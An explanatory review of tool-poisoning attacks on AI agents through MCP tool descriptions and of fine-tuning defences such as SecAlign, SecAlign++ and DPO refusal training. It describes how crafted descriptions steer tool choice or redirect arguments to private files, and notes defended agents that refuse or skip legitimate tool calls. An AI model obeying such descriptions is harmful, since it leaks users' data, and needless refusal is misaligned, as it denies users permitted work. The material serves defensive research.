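# Fine-tuning language models to resist poisoned tool descriptions: the cost in ordinary tool selection

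## How a tool description steers an agent's choice

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out tasks by calling tools, pieces of software that read a file, search the web, send a message or make a payment. The model relies on a short text, the tool description, to learn what a tool does and when and how to call it, because it does not see the tool's code. Outside developers write many of these descriptions, and an attacker can word one so that the agent chooses or uses a tool against the user's interest. Security researchers call this attack tool poisoning and the text a poisoned description.

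Developers can respond by fine-tuning the model, which means continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, until poisoned descriptions no longer sway it. But the model needs tool descriptions for its ordinary work, so training it to discount them could make it worse at choosing tools when none of the descriptions are poisoned.

### From a request to a tool call

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a project report saved on a laptop. The host, the application that runs the model, has already gathered a definition of every tool the agent may use. Each definition has a name, a description and an input schema, which lists the arguments the tool needs (such as a file path) and their types.

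Many hosts gather these definitions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes its three roles: the host, the servers that supply tools, and the clients inside the host, each of which keeps a connection to one server. When a client connects, it requests the server's list of tools. The description field in that list is free text, and *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) notes that the protocol doesn't limit its length or content. The paper also reports an inspection of the code of eleven agent frameworks, none of which checked a description before placing it in the model's context, the text the model reads before it answers.

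The agent then runs in a loop, which *Subverting Tool Arguments* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) breaks into steps. The model compares the request with the descriptions to decide whether it needs a tool, and which one. It then writes a call with a value for each argument. The host intercepts the call, runs the tool and adds the output to the conversation. The model reads the output and either calls another tool or answers the user. System instructions, tool definitions, the user's words and earlier outputs all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the architecture doesn't strictly separate instructions from documentation.

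### One request, two file readers

Suppose the agent has two tools that can read the report. `read_file` opens plain-text files on the laptop. `open_document`, which comes from an outside developer's server, uploads a file and returns its text. It is meant for converting scanned pages but also accepts plain text. If both descriptions are accurate, a good model sends the plain-text report to `read_file` and a scanned contract to `open_document`. Now suppose an attacker controls the description of `open_document`.

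The attacker may want the agent to choose the wrong tool. A description that falsely claims `open_document` is the most accurate reader for every kind of file may be enough to make it do so. The report then goes to the attacker's server, but the user still gets a normal summary and so has no reason to look further.

An attacker may also leave the choice of tool alone and target its arguments. `open_document` is the right tool for the scanned contract, but a poisoned description can lead the model to pass it the path of a private key instead of the contract's path. The tool then runs as specified, but on a file the user never named. Dai and colleagues build their own example on this pattern.

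A poisoned description can also do damage when the agent never calls `open_document`, because the text is still in the context and can change how the model uses another, legitimate tool. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built attacks of this kind in *MCP-ITP*, in which a request to read a file leads the agent to alter a sensitive one. Monitoring the poisoned tool for suspicious calls would not help, because the agent never calls it.

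Poisoned descriptions also differ in their wording, which matters more for training. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit from implicit poisoning. Explicit poisoning gives the model a command, such as to read a private file before using the tool. Implicit poisoning makes a false but ordinary-looking claim, like the one about accuracy. A command to open a private file is unusual in documentation, so a filter or a trained model has an unusual feature to detect. A false claim looks like any other, and exposing it means comparing the description with the tool's code, which the model cannot see. Li and colleagues also use the word "implicit", but for attacks in which the agent never calls the poisoned tool, whatever the wording.

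The distinction is not always clear in practice. Ye and colleagues give the example of two competing MCP servers, Context7 and exa-mcp-server, which both fetch programming documentation. The Exa tool's description includes strong praise and instructions to use the tool for any coding task, and a model may call it even when the user has asked for Context7 by name. Ye and colleagues class this as implicit poisoning, although part of the description is plainly instruction and a reader could as easily take it for marketing.

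### Why a description is harder to distrust than an email

Tool poisoning is a form of prompt injection, in which a model obeys text from an untrusted source as if its user or operator had written it. In the better-known forms, the text arrives in a web page, an email or a document that a tool has fetched. The model can then follow the simple rule of using the content as information and ignoring any instructions in it.

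A model that ignores instructions from outsiders will call tools badly, because tool descriptions written by outsiders contain instructions it needs, such as "Use this tool for scanned pages". Anthropic's *Tool use (function calling)* advised developers to write extremely detailed descriptions, since these are "by far the most important factor in tool performance".

Hosts typically load tool descriptions into the system prompt, which also holds the operator's instructions. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, its interface does this automatically. Shen and colleagues argue that models therefore treat text in a description as a system-level instruction. *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark of tool poisoning, stresses that this text also takes effect before any tool has run.

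In its specification, Model Context Protocol (2025) tells hosts to treat descriptions of tool behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and to get the user's consent before the agent invokes any tool. This lets the user review the call, but only after the model has read the description and chosen the tool.

### Four measures

Researchers need separate measures of how well an attack works and how well the agent works. The two file readers can illustrate all four measures.

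*Attack success rate* is the share of attacked cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. If 100 users ask for summaries of plain-text reports while `open_document` has its poisoned description, and the agent sends 80 of the reports to `open_document`, the rate is 80%. The agent might have sent some of those reports there anyway, so the rate means little unless it is compared with the rate for honest descriptions.

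*Clean tool-selection accuracy* is the share of requests for which the model picks the right tool when no description is poisoned, such as `read_file` for plain text or `open_document` for scans. Undefended models, which have not been trained to resist attacks, already fall short of 100%. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) reports 81.7% with ten tools on offer and 62.5% with forty. A fair test of resistance training therefore has to compare the trained model with its undefended version on the same requests and with the same number of tools.

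*Benign utility* is the share of whole tasks an agent completes when there is no attack. It can change independently of tool-selection accuracy. An agent that opens a plain-text report with an unpoisoned `open_document` instead of `read_file` has picked the wrong tool but may still deliver a good summary. An agent can also pick `read_file` correctly and then fail the task by emailing the summary to the wrong colleague. A model could therefore lose some accuracy in choosing tools with hardly any change in benign utility, at least while the available tools overlap in what they do.

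*Utility under attack* is the share of the user's tasks that the agent still completes while an attack is present. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter version, which counts a task as completed only if the agent also causes none of the harm the attacker intended. An agent that summarizes a report well but also leaks it to the attacker's server therefore fails the task. The benchmark has 97 tasks in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking environments. It pairs these with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. Its injections are in the data that tools return, so a good score is only indirect evidence about poisoned descriptions.

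### How far wording moves the choice

The form of tool definitions affects how well agents perform even without an attacker. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on rewritten tool definitions. The rewrites merged or split tools, for example, but kept the available actions the same. Success rates ranged from 0% to 97% depending on the version. Because the rewrites changed the tools' structure as well as their wording, the results provide little evidence about the effect of descriptions alone.

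Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ToolTweak*, came closer to isolating the effect of the text. They took ten everyday jobs, such as weather forecasts and email validation, and gave the agent five real tools suited to each job, with 100 user requests per job. An even split would give each tool 20% of the requests. A language model acting as the attacker then rewrote the name and description of one target tool over ten rounds, using how often the agent picked the tool to guide the next revision. The tool's parameters stayed fixed, and the researchers shuffled the order of the tools because one model, Qwen 2.5, had favoured whichever came first. For comparison, they also tried adding a fixed suffix to the original description, consisting of a few sentences of praise and claimed endorsements. The table gives the average percentage of requests that went to the target tool.

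| Model | Original text | ToolTweak | Fixed suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2 | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.0 | 73.6 | 76.4 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9 | 50.7 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9 | 48.7 | 56.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.9 | 45.9 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 34.0 | 38.1 |

The ToolTweak column shows the best of the ten rounds, which makes the attack look more effective, and the attacker could change tool names as well as descriptions. The suffix changed only the description, yet it did better than ToolTweak on five of the six models. Any of the five tools could do the job, so the attacks harmed competing developers but not necessarily the user.

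In *Attractive Metadata Attack*, Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a malicious tool meant to collect confidential personal data. Their agents worked in ten simulated settings, including IT operations and portfolio management, and held personal data that the system prompt marked as confidential. The attacker could shape the tool's name, description and parameters, and did not need to include commands in them.

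The headline attack success rate of 81% to 95% applies to an attacker who knows the agent's field and its tools. The rate was 95.6% against Gemma 3 27B, 94.8% against Llama 3.3 70B, 94.5% against Qwen 2.5 32B and 81.4% against GPT-4o-mini. Without that knowledge, it fell to 83.1% for Gemma, 76.6% for Llama, 39.0% for Qwen and 23.1% for GPT-4o-mini. When the attacker had that knowledge, the agents still completed between 86% and nearly 100% of their tasks, so users would have had little reason to suspect anything.

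All of these models are now old, but newer models have the same weakness. In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai and colleagues refined natural-sounding descriptions against Llama 3.3 70B, then tested them unchanged on other models. With ten tools to choose from, GPT-5 chose the malicious tool in 90% to 92% of cases across two benchmarks, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 75%. They also reran the method of Mo and colleagues, which reached 64% to 67% on GPT-5. People were no better than the filters at spotting Dai and colleagues' descriptions. When asked to rank six texts by how suspicious they seemed, people placed these almost level with the honest one.

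Newer models are also vulnerable to manipulated arguments. In *Subverting Tool Arguments*, Dai and colleagues got GPT-5.6-Luna to call the target tool with the attacker's value, without alerting any of five detectors, in 63% to 100% of cases depending on the benchmark. Across the models they tested, the attack was weakest where the user's request stated the value outright, presumably because the description then has to override the user's value rather than supply a missing one.

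The best recent models do far better against commands to steal data. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models on 45 attack scenarios, most of them explicit commands. The attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time against Claude Fable 5, 1.5% against Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4% against GPT-5.5 and 49.7% against Amazon Nova Pro. Opus 4.8 cited the poisoned description in 223 refusals.

Commands in tool descriptions can still steer current models, so the evidence does not quite show that these models have learned to resist commands while remaining open to claims. When a description emphatically told the model to prefer the attacker's tool, GPT-5 still chose that tool in 43% and 77% of cases on the two benchmarks in *Spoofing the Toolbox*. In *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), a small pilot, a language model that shortlists tools for an agent let a poisoned tool through in all 39 tasks when the tool's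 description demanded selection, and in none when the wording was softer. Soft wording seems to work mainly when the attacker has searched for an effective version. The rates that Shaikh and Montaruli measured may therefore be low as much because the commands called for theft as because they were commands. An instruction to prefer one file reader over another is not alarming, and it looks much like the guidance in honest descriptions.

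## How a model is trained to resist poisoned descriptions

Resistance training starts with a working model and a set of examples that contain simulated attacks. For each example, the developer supplies an answer the model should give. Training software computes how probable the model makes that answer and converts the probability into a number called the loss, which falls as the probability rises. The software then shifts the model's weights (the numbers that determine what it writes) slightly to lower the loss. It repeats this over thousands of examples, often going through the set three times.

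A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. These products are tiny, so researchers work with their natural logarithms. An answer of 50 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a log-probability of about −35.

Researchers designed the early training recipes to resist injections in documents, emails and web pages. Later recipes for tool descriptions reuse many of the same parts.

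### Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers

The simplest method is to train the model to imitate correct answers to inputs that contain attacks. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Llama-7B and Mistral-7B.

The first step is to change the format of the input. A small program puts the developer's instruction in one section and the untrusted data in another, and marks the sections with reserved tokens. It also deletes any text in the data that could pass for one of these tokens. An attacker can still write instructions in the data section, but cannot close it and open a new instruction section.

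The training examples came from Cleaned Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with sample answers. Half of the examples stayed as they were, to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. In a quarter, the researchers added an instruction from some other example to the end of the data. In the last quarter, they added a fake answer and then the new instruction, which makes the original task look finished. (Examples with no data section stayed clean, since there was nowhere to put an injection.) The target was always the answer to the original instruction. For an input $x$ and a correct answer $y_w$, the loss is

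$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y_w \mid x)$$

This is zero when the model is certain of the correct answer, and it grows as that answer becomes less probable.

Neither model had yet learned to follow instructions, and the training updated all of their weights. They therefore learned to follow instructions at the same time as they learned to take them from only one section.

In tests without tools, handwritten attacks then succeeded at most 2% of the time. An automated attack that uses the model's own gradients to search for effective text still succeeded 58% of the time against Llama and 56% against Mistral, down from 97% and 99%. The quality of ordinary answers, also tested without tools, hardly changed. A judge model preferred Llama's answers to a reference model's 67.2% of the time without the defence and 67.6% with it, while Mistral's score fell from 80.0% to 78.7%.

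### Adding the wrong answer

In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) traced the remaining weakness to the training loss. When a classifier sorts images into ten categories, making the right one more probable makes the wrong ones less probable. A language model with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens has $V^L$ possible answers of length $L$, or about $10^{450}$ answers of 100 tokens if the vocabulary has 32,000. Making one answer more probable must make some others less probable, but not necessarily the one the attacker wants.

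The researchers therefore trained the model on preference pairs, each with an attacked input, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Software builds the pairs without human labour. It takes an example that has data and adds the instruction from a second example to that data. The collection's existing answer to the first instruction becomes the chosen answer, and its answer to the second becomes the rejected one. In the paper's illustration, the developer asks for a Python function that tests whether a number is prime, and the injected text asks whether dinosaurs exist. The chosen answer is the function, and the rejected answer is that dinosaurs are extinct. In 90% of the pairs, the researchers only added the second instruction to the end of the data, and in the other 10% they also put a fake answer before it.

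One could train on such pairs by raising the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowering that of the rejected one without limit, but this tends to make the model incoherent. Chen and colleagues instead used direct preference optimization (DPO), which compares the model with a frozen copy of itself. Its loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)$$

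Here $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the changes that training has made to the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected answer:

$$\Delta_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

$$\Delta_l = \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

The other symbols have the following meanings:

- $x$ is the input, including the injection.
- $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one (for "win" and "lose").
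- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under the model in training, whose weights are $\theta$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the same answer under the reference model, the frozen copy from before this training.
- $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly a given change counts.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

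Before training, the model and its reference are identical, so $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are both 0. The loss is then $-\log \sigma(0) = -\log 0.5$, or 0.693, whatever the two answers are.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 5 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 15. The chosen answer is now about 150 times as probable as before, and the rejected one is about 3 million times less probable. The expression inside $\sigma$ is 0.1 × (5 + 15) = 2. Since $\sigma(2)$ is 0.881, the loss is 0.127.

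The size of each update is proportional to $1-\sigma$, which shrinks as the gap between the two changes grows. In this example, it falls from 0.5 to 0.119. The constant $\beta$ affects how far the model moves from its reference. With $\beta$ = 1, a gap of 2 would bring the loss down to 0.127, but with $\beta$ = 0.1 it takes a gap of 20. Because the loss depends only on the gap, DPO can make the chosen answer less probable. A fall of 5 for the chosen answer and 25 for the rejected one would give the same loss.

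The rejected answers greatly improved security. On Llama-7B, the average log-probability of the attacker's answer was −140 after StruQ training and about −300 after SecAlign. The recipes were also tested on two models that already followed instructions. The strongest attack on Mistral-7B-Instruct succeeded in 27% of cases after StruQ training and 1% after SecAlign. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, it succeeded in 45% of cases after StruQ and 8% after SecAlign. Scores for ordinary answers stayed level with the undefended models' scores, but these tests again did not involve tools.

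### Training an adapter instead of the whole model

DPO needs two models in memory, the one in training and its reference. To save memory, Chen and colleagues trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights, and left the original weights alone. For each weight matrix $W$ that the developer chooses to adapt, the model uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two narrow matrices, $r$ is their shared inner dimension (the rank), and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. A matrix with 8,192 rows and columns has about 67 million entries. At rank 32, $B$ and $A$ together have about 524,000, or 0.8% as many. Developers normally start with $B$ at zero, so that the adapter has no effect at first and the DPO loss begins at exactly 0.693.

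Because $W$ doesn't change, removing the adapter restores the undefended model. A developer can also lower $\alpha$ after training to get a model between the defended and undefended ones. A small adapter can still change behaviour a lot. SecAlign, for example, made the attacker's answers that improbable by training less than 0.5% of the weights.

### SecAlign++

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) found that SecAlign considerably damaged ordinary performance when applied to larger models and agent tasks. The paper's revised recipe, also called Meta-SecAlign (or SecAlign++ by other researchers), keeps the DPO loss but changes the training data.

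Chat models receive messages labelled by role, such as "system" for the operator's instructions and "user" for the user's request. The SecAlign++ recipe adds an "input" role for untrusted text from documents, web pages and tools. The model learns to follow instructions in the system and user messages and to ignore those in the input. The developer decides which sources to trust when assigning the roles, so the model does not learn to judge this itself.

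SecAlign++ also varies the position of the injections. SecAlign had put all of them at the end of the data, so the model could learn to ignore whichever instruction came last, a shortcut that relies on the attack's position instead of its harmful content. At the start of an agent's task, the last instruction is the user's own request. In one example from the paper, a user asks an agent to read a file of notices from a landlord and adjust a rent payment. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained with injections only at the end returned an empty message. SecAlign++ puts 45% of the injections at the start of the data and 45% at the end. The other 10% begin with a fake answer and also go at the end, because they have to follow the task they pretend to complete. With this mix, the model called the file-reading tool.

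Finally, SecAlign++ takes its sample answers from the model being trained, before it has been defended. The original recipe took them from an older OpenAI model, so part of the training went into imitating that model's style. In SecAlign++, the undefended model's answer to the trusted instruction, with no injection present, becomes the chosen answer, and its answer to the injected instruction alone becomes the rejected one. The model can produce both answers despite being vulnerable because it is never given the two instructions together.

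Chen and colleagues repeated the training with answers written by GPT-5, a stronger model, and tested the result on InjecAgent, a benchmark of injections in tool outputs. Attacks succeeded in 28.5% of cases, compared with 0.5% when the model had written its own answers. The researchers attribute this to the mismatch in style. Making GPT-5's version of the attacker's answer improbable may have less effect on the version the model itself would write. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) relies even more on the model's own output. It uses self-distillation, which trains the model to reproduce its own word probabilities from clean inputs.

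The full data set has 19,157 pairs. Training the 70-billion-parameter model for three passes over it took seven hours on eight Nvidia H200 processors, and training an 8-billion-parameter model took less than half an hour on eight H100s. None of the pairs involves a tool, but the training still helped the model resist injections in tool outputs. Without the defense, 53.8% of the InjecAgent attacks had succeeded.

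However, SecAlign++ leaves tool descriptions in the system message, where the model learns to follow instructions. Dai and colleagues tested the attack from *Subverting Tool Arguments* on SecAlign-defended models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. It succeeded in all cases on a 16-item benchmark and in 56% to 60% of cases on MCPTox. Two other attacks, which add explicit commands to descriptions, succeeded in 0% to 38% of cases on the 16-item benchmark, so the training seems to offer some protection when a description reads like an injection.

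Moving tool descriptions into the input role could make the model ignore their legitimate guidance as well as poisoned instructions. Training therefore has to teach the model to tell the two apart.

### A recipe for tool descriptions

In the same November 2026 paper, Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B in two stages on pairs made from descriptions that their own attack had poisoned. They used DPO with $\beta$ = 0.1, a rank-16 adapter, and the undefended model as the reference.

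The first stage trains the model to resist poisoned descriptions. Each input combines a legitimate request with a poisoned description. The rejected answer is the tool call the attacker wants, and the chosen answer is the call the user needs. The researchers checked the chosen answer against the correct arguments. For the file readers, the request might be to summarise a scanned contract while the description of `open_document` steers the model towards a private key. The rejected answer would call `open_document` with the path of the key, and the chosen answer would call it with the path of the contract.

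Both calls in this pair use the same tool. Many of the real pairs are probably similar, because the paper's benchmarks mostly concern attacks on an argument of a tool the request requires anyway. Such pairs teach the model which value to pass but little about which tool to choose.

A model trained only on these pairs might learn that making no tool call is safest. The second stage is meant to prevent this by using clean descriptions, with the correct call as the chosen answer and an invalid or empty output as the rejected answer.

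This teaches the model to call a tool when it should, but never contrasts the right tool with a plausible wrong one. If a user wants a summary of a plain-text report, the chosen answer is a call to `read_file` and the rejected answer might be no call at all. The pair doesn't include the mistake most worth preventing, a call to `open_document` with the report's path.

The loss can therefore fall while the choice of tool gets worse. In an invented example, the undefended model calls `read_file` (the chosen answer) with probability 0.70, calls `open_document` with probability 0.25 and returns nothing (the rejected answer) with probability 0.05. After training, the probabilities are 0.45 for `read_file`, just under 0.55 for `open_document` and 0.00005 for an empty output. The log-probability of the chosen answer has fallen by 0.44 and that of the rejected answer by 6.91. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the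 loss for this pair has fallen from 0.693 to 0.421, even though the model is now more likely to call `open_document`, the wrong tool, than `read_file`.

The loss allows this outcome but does not push the model towards it. The large fall in the empty output's probability outweighs the small fall in the right call's, and the wrong call's probability is not in the formula. A pair with `read_file` as the chosen call and `open_document` as the rejected one would penalise the mistake directly.

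The trained model chose tools less accurately on clean requests than the undefended model. Dai and colleagues did not test whether the missing contrast caused this, for example by repeating the second stage with wrong tools as the rejected answers.

### Training a model to refuse

A developer can also train a model to refuse. *MCP Safety Training* (Halloran, May 2025) does this for agents that use MCP file tools. The attacks in its training data are harmful requests, not poisoned descriptions. The requests are written in friendly, casual language, without the alarming words that usually make a model refuse.

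To collect training and test examples, Halloran started with a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities and had GPT-4o identify which exploits an agent could carry out with ten file tools. GPT-4o then wrote the sequence of tool calls and an innocent-sounding request for each. This produced 1,035 attacks for training and 115 for testing. Halloran added 1,035 benign requests for training and 171 for testing.

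For an attack, the chosen answer is a fixed refusal message and the rejected answer is the tool calls that would carry out the attack. For a benign request, the chosen answer is the correct call, and the rejected answer replaces the tool with its opposite, such as `write_file` instead of `read_file`. Unlike the second stage of Dai and colleagues' recipe, these pairs contrast one tool with another. But the contrast is easy, because few models would confuse reading a file with writing one, so the pairs give little practice in choosing between two tools that can both read a file.

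Halloran trained eight models with up to 14 billion parameters and had each respond to every test attack ten times. The strictest measure counts an attack as refused only if the model refuses it all ten times. By this measure, no undefended model refused more than 23.8% of the attacks. After DPO, the best model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused about a third.

This may understate what DPO can do, because the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was roughly 300 to 600 times smaller than in SecAlign and SecAlign++. But training one of the models for 90 passes instead of 15 brought no significant improvement.

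The trained models accepted nearly all the benign test requests, meaning only that they did not refuse them. A call to the wrong tool would also count as acceptance, so the result does not show whether clean tool-selection accuracy changed.

Refusal is the right response when the request itself is harmful, but it suits poisoned descriptions less well because the user's request is legitimate. Suppose an agent refuses to summarise a report because the description of `open_document` is poisoned. It stops the attack but fails the user, even though it could have used `read_file` to produce the summary. Refusing lowers the agent's utility under attack and gives an attacker who only wants to disrupt the agent what they want.

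*Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Halloran, 2026), a follow-up, compared DPO with SafeDPO, a variant that adds an offset to the loss based on labels for safe and unsafe answers. It also tested a method that doesn't change the model's weights. For each request, this method retrieves similar training examples and adds them to the prompt, with instructions to follow the good ones and avoid the bad ones. The table gives the average percentage of responses to attacks in which the model refused, a more lenient measure than the one above.

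| Model | Undefended | DPO | SafeDPO | Retrieved examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 45 | 47 | 63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | 43 | 45 | 95 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 | 31 | 40 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14 | 15 | 13 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16 | 18 | 19 | 64 |

Training alone never raised the refusal rate above 47%, and it had almost no effect on the two DeepSeek models, which had learned step-by-step reasoning from a larger model. Retrieved examples worked better than training on every model except the smallest. They came from the same data as the training pairs, so the data evidently contained useful information that the models hadn't learned through DPO. Halloran checked for side effects with general chat benchmarks and a different set of models, so it is again unclear how refusal training affects tool selection.

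## The measured loss in clean tool selection

*Subverting Tool Arguments*, the November 2026 paper that describes the two-stage recipe, gives the most direct measurement of the loss. Dai and colleagues compared the trained Qwen3.8-27B with the undefended model on examples kept out of the training data. The undefended model picked the right tool for 93.3% of clean requests and the trained model for 78.0%, a loss of 15.3 percentage points.

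In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai and colleagues used no defence and found that raising the number of tools from ten to forty lowered the tool-selection score by 19.2 points. Resistance training caused almost as large a drop, although the two figures come from different tests.

The training made the model much harder to attack. The researchers tested it against GRAFT, their own attack and the source of the poisoned descriptions used in training, and against nine attacks that were not in its training. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

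| Attack | How it produces descriptions | Undefended | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAFT (used in training) | Search guided by the agent's responses | 84.4 | 37.8 |
| AttackMove | Search guided by the agent's responses | 68.9 | 28.9 |
| MCP-ITP | Search guided by the agent's responses | 66.7 | 26.7 |
| CTH-Luna | Attacker model trained by reinforcement learning | 85.0 | 22.2 |
| CTH-Terra | Attacker model trained by reinforcement learning | 71.1 | 17.8 |
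| PISmith-Nano | Attacker model trained by reinforcement learning | 55.6 | 0.0 |
| PISmith-4o | Attacker model trained by reinforcement learning | 44.4 | 0.0 |
| Combined | Fixed template | 82.1 | 6.7 |
| Enhanced-1 | Fixed template | 75.6 | 33.3 |
| Enhanced-2 | Fixed template | 73.3 | 13.3 |

On average, the nine unfamiliar attacks succeeded in 69% of cases before training and 17% after, so the model learned more than GRAFT's particular phrasing. GRAFT remained the most successful attack, perhaps because its descriptions read like documentation while most of the others add a command. This can't be the whole explanation, because Enhanced-1, a crude template with an openly worded command, still worked a third of the time.

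It is also unclear whether Dai and colleagues re-optimised GRAFT against the trained model. If they did not, an attacker who did could probably exceed 37.8%.

### Why MMLU did not show the loss

Dai and colleagues also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, including law and chemistry. The model scored 85.26% before training and 85.31% after, which they took as a sign that its general reasoning was intact.

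MMLU could hardly have revealed the damage to tool selection, because its questions come with four possible answers and no tool definitions. The model only has to pick an answer, so it never compares two tool descriptions, decides whether a request needs a tool or writes a call. Every training pair included a tool description. Training that changed only how the model reads such descriptions would leave its MMLU answers almost unchanged. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, enough to detect a drop of even two points, so noise does not explain why the damage didn't show up.

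A test that involves tools can also miss a loss if it is too easy. *AgentAlign*, a method for fine-tuning agents to refuse harmful requests, seemed to do little harm when its developers tested it on the harmless requests in a safety benchmark. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) repeated the comparison for Qwen3-4B on harder tasks, which require several correct calls in sequence. The model's score fell from 64% to 17% on one benchmark and from 86% to 65% on another, API-Bank. The paper attributes these drops to the model having learned to refuse or avoid tool calls.

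### How firm the figure is

The 15.3-point loss comes from one model and one training recipe. The preference pairs used in training compared whole calls, including their arguments, but the accuracy figure covers only the choice of tool. Dai and colleagues did not report how often the trained model filled in the arguments correctly on clean requests. A correct call needs both the right tool and the right arguments, so at most 78.0% of the trained model's clean calls were fully correct, and the true share could be much lower.

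It would help to know what kind of mistakes the model made. While optimising GRAFT, the researchers sorted the agent's responses into five groups:

- the call the attacker wanted
- the right tool with wrong arguments, from the attacker's point of view
- the wrong tool
- the wrong tool with wrong arguments
- no tool call at all

They published no such breakdown for the clean requests. If a user wants a summary of a plain-text report and the trained model makes no call, the host can detect this and try again. A refusal would at least tell the user that something had gone wrong. Sending the report to a legitimate `open_document` tool would do little harm, but a wrong choice between a tool that archives a file and one that deletes it could be serious. All of these outcomes count equally in the 78.0%.

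An excess of missing calls would be surprising, because the second stage of training was meant to prevent them. The loss occurred despite that stage, and measuring how much the stage reduced it would require a version trained on the first stage alone.

The appendix on training also omits the size of the test set. Of the 20 attack success rates in the table, 18 equal a whole number of cases out of 45, after rounding. For example, 38 out of 45 is 84.4% and 17 out of 45 is 37.8%. This suggests, but does not prove, that most of the attack tests used 45 cases.

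The size of the clean test is harder to determine. With 45 requests, the undefended model's 93.3% could be 42 correct, but the trained model's 78.0% isn't possible, since 35 correct would be 77.8%. The smallest single test set that gives both percentages has 150 requests, with 140 correct before training and 117 after. Elsewhere, the researchers generated ten requests per tool for optimising the attack and three per task for testing it. Fifteen tools could therefore explain both 150 and 45, but this is a guess.

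The size matters because a small test leaves a lot to chance. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two accuracies and each model answered $n$ independent requests, an approximate 95% interval for the loss is

$$(a_1 - a_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a_1(1-a_1)}{n} + \frac{a_2(1-a_2)}{n}}$$

With 45 requests, the interval runs from roughly 1 to 29 points, so the true loss could be trivial or twice the reported one. With 150, it runs from about 8 to 23 points, so the loss is substantial even at the low end.

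This formula relies on the normal approximation, which is unreliable for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, 95% intervals for a single model contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which works better near 0% and 100%. The choice makes little difference here. With 42 and 35 correct answers out of 45, an interval for the gap in accuracy built from Wilson limits is about 1 to 30 points.

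Comparing the two models request by request could matter more. Both presumably answered the same requests, so the informative cases are those where one model was right and the other wrong. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends such paired comparisons for small evaluations because they cancel the noise from some items being harder than others. Dai and colleagues did not publish the counts this requires. If there were 45 requests, and the training made seven correct choices wrong and no wrong choices right, the interval would narrow to about 5 to 26 points. If it made twelve correct choices wrong and five wrong choices right, the net loss would be the same, but the interval would run from −2 to 33 points, and a true loss of zero would be possible.

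These intervals leave out two other sources of uncertainty. Several test requests probably concerned the same tool, and a model that misreads one description may fail on all of them, so 45 requests could be only as informative as far fewer independent ones. The researchers also reported only one training run. They repeated GRAFT against the undefended model with random sampling, and three runs on MCPTox averaged 83.6%, compared with 88.0% when the model always chose its most probable token. These runs don't show how much clean accuracy would vary if someone retrained the model with the examples in a different order.

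Such omissions are common. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics. Some loss of clean accuracy is likely in this experiment, but 15 points is a rough estimate, and it would be unwise to apply it to other models.

### What attack success leaves out

A model that never calls a tool has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Dai and colleagues gave this possibility as their reason for testing clean requests.

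Reluctance to call tools probably explains only part of the improvement. On clean requests, the trained model was 84% as accurate as the undefended model. The same proportional drop would have lowered GRAFT's success rate from 84.4% to about 71%, but it fell to 37.8%. Most of the fall must therefore have another cause, unless poisoned descriptions make the trained model much more reluctant to act than clean ones do.

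Ruling that out would require the model's utility under attack, which here means how often it made the call the user wanted despite the poisoned description. The paper doesn't give this figure. When an attack on `open_document` fails, the agent may have opened the user's contract as requested or done nothing.

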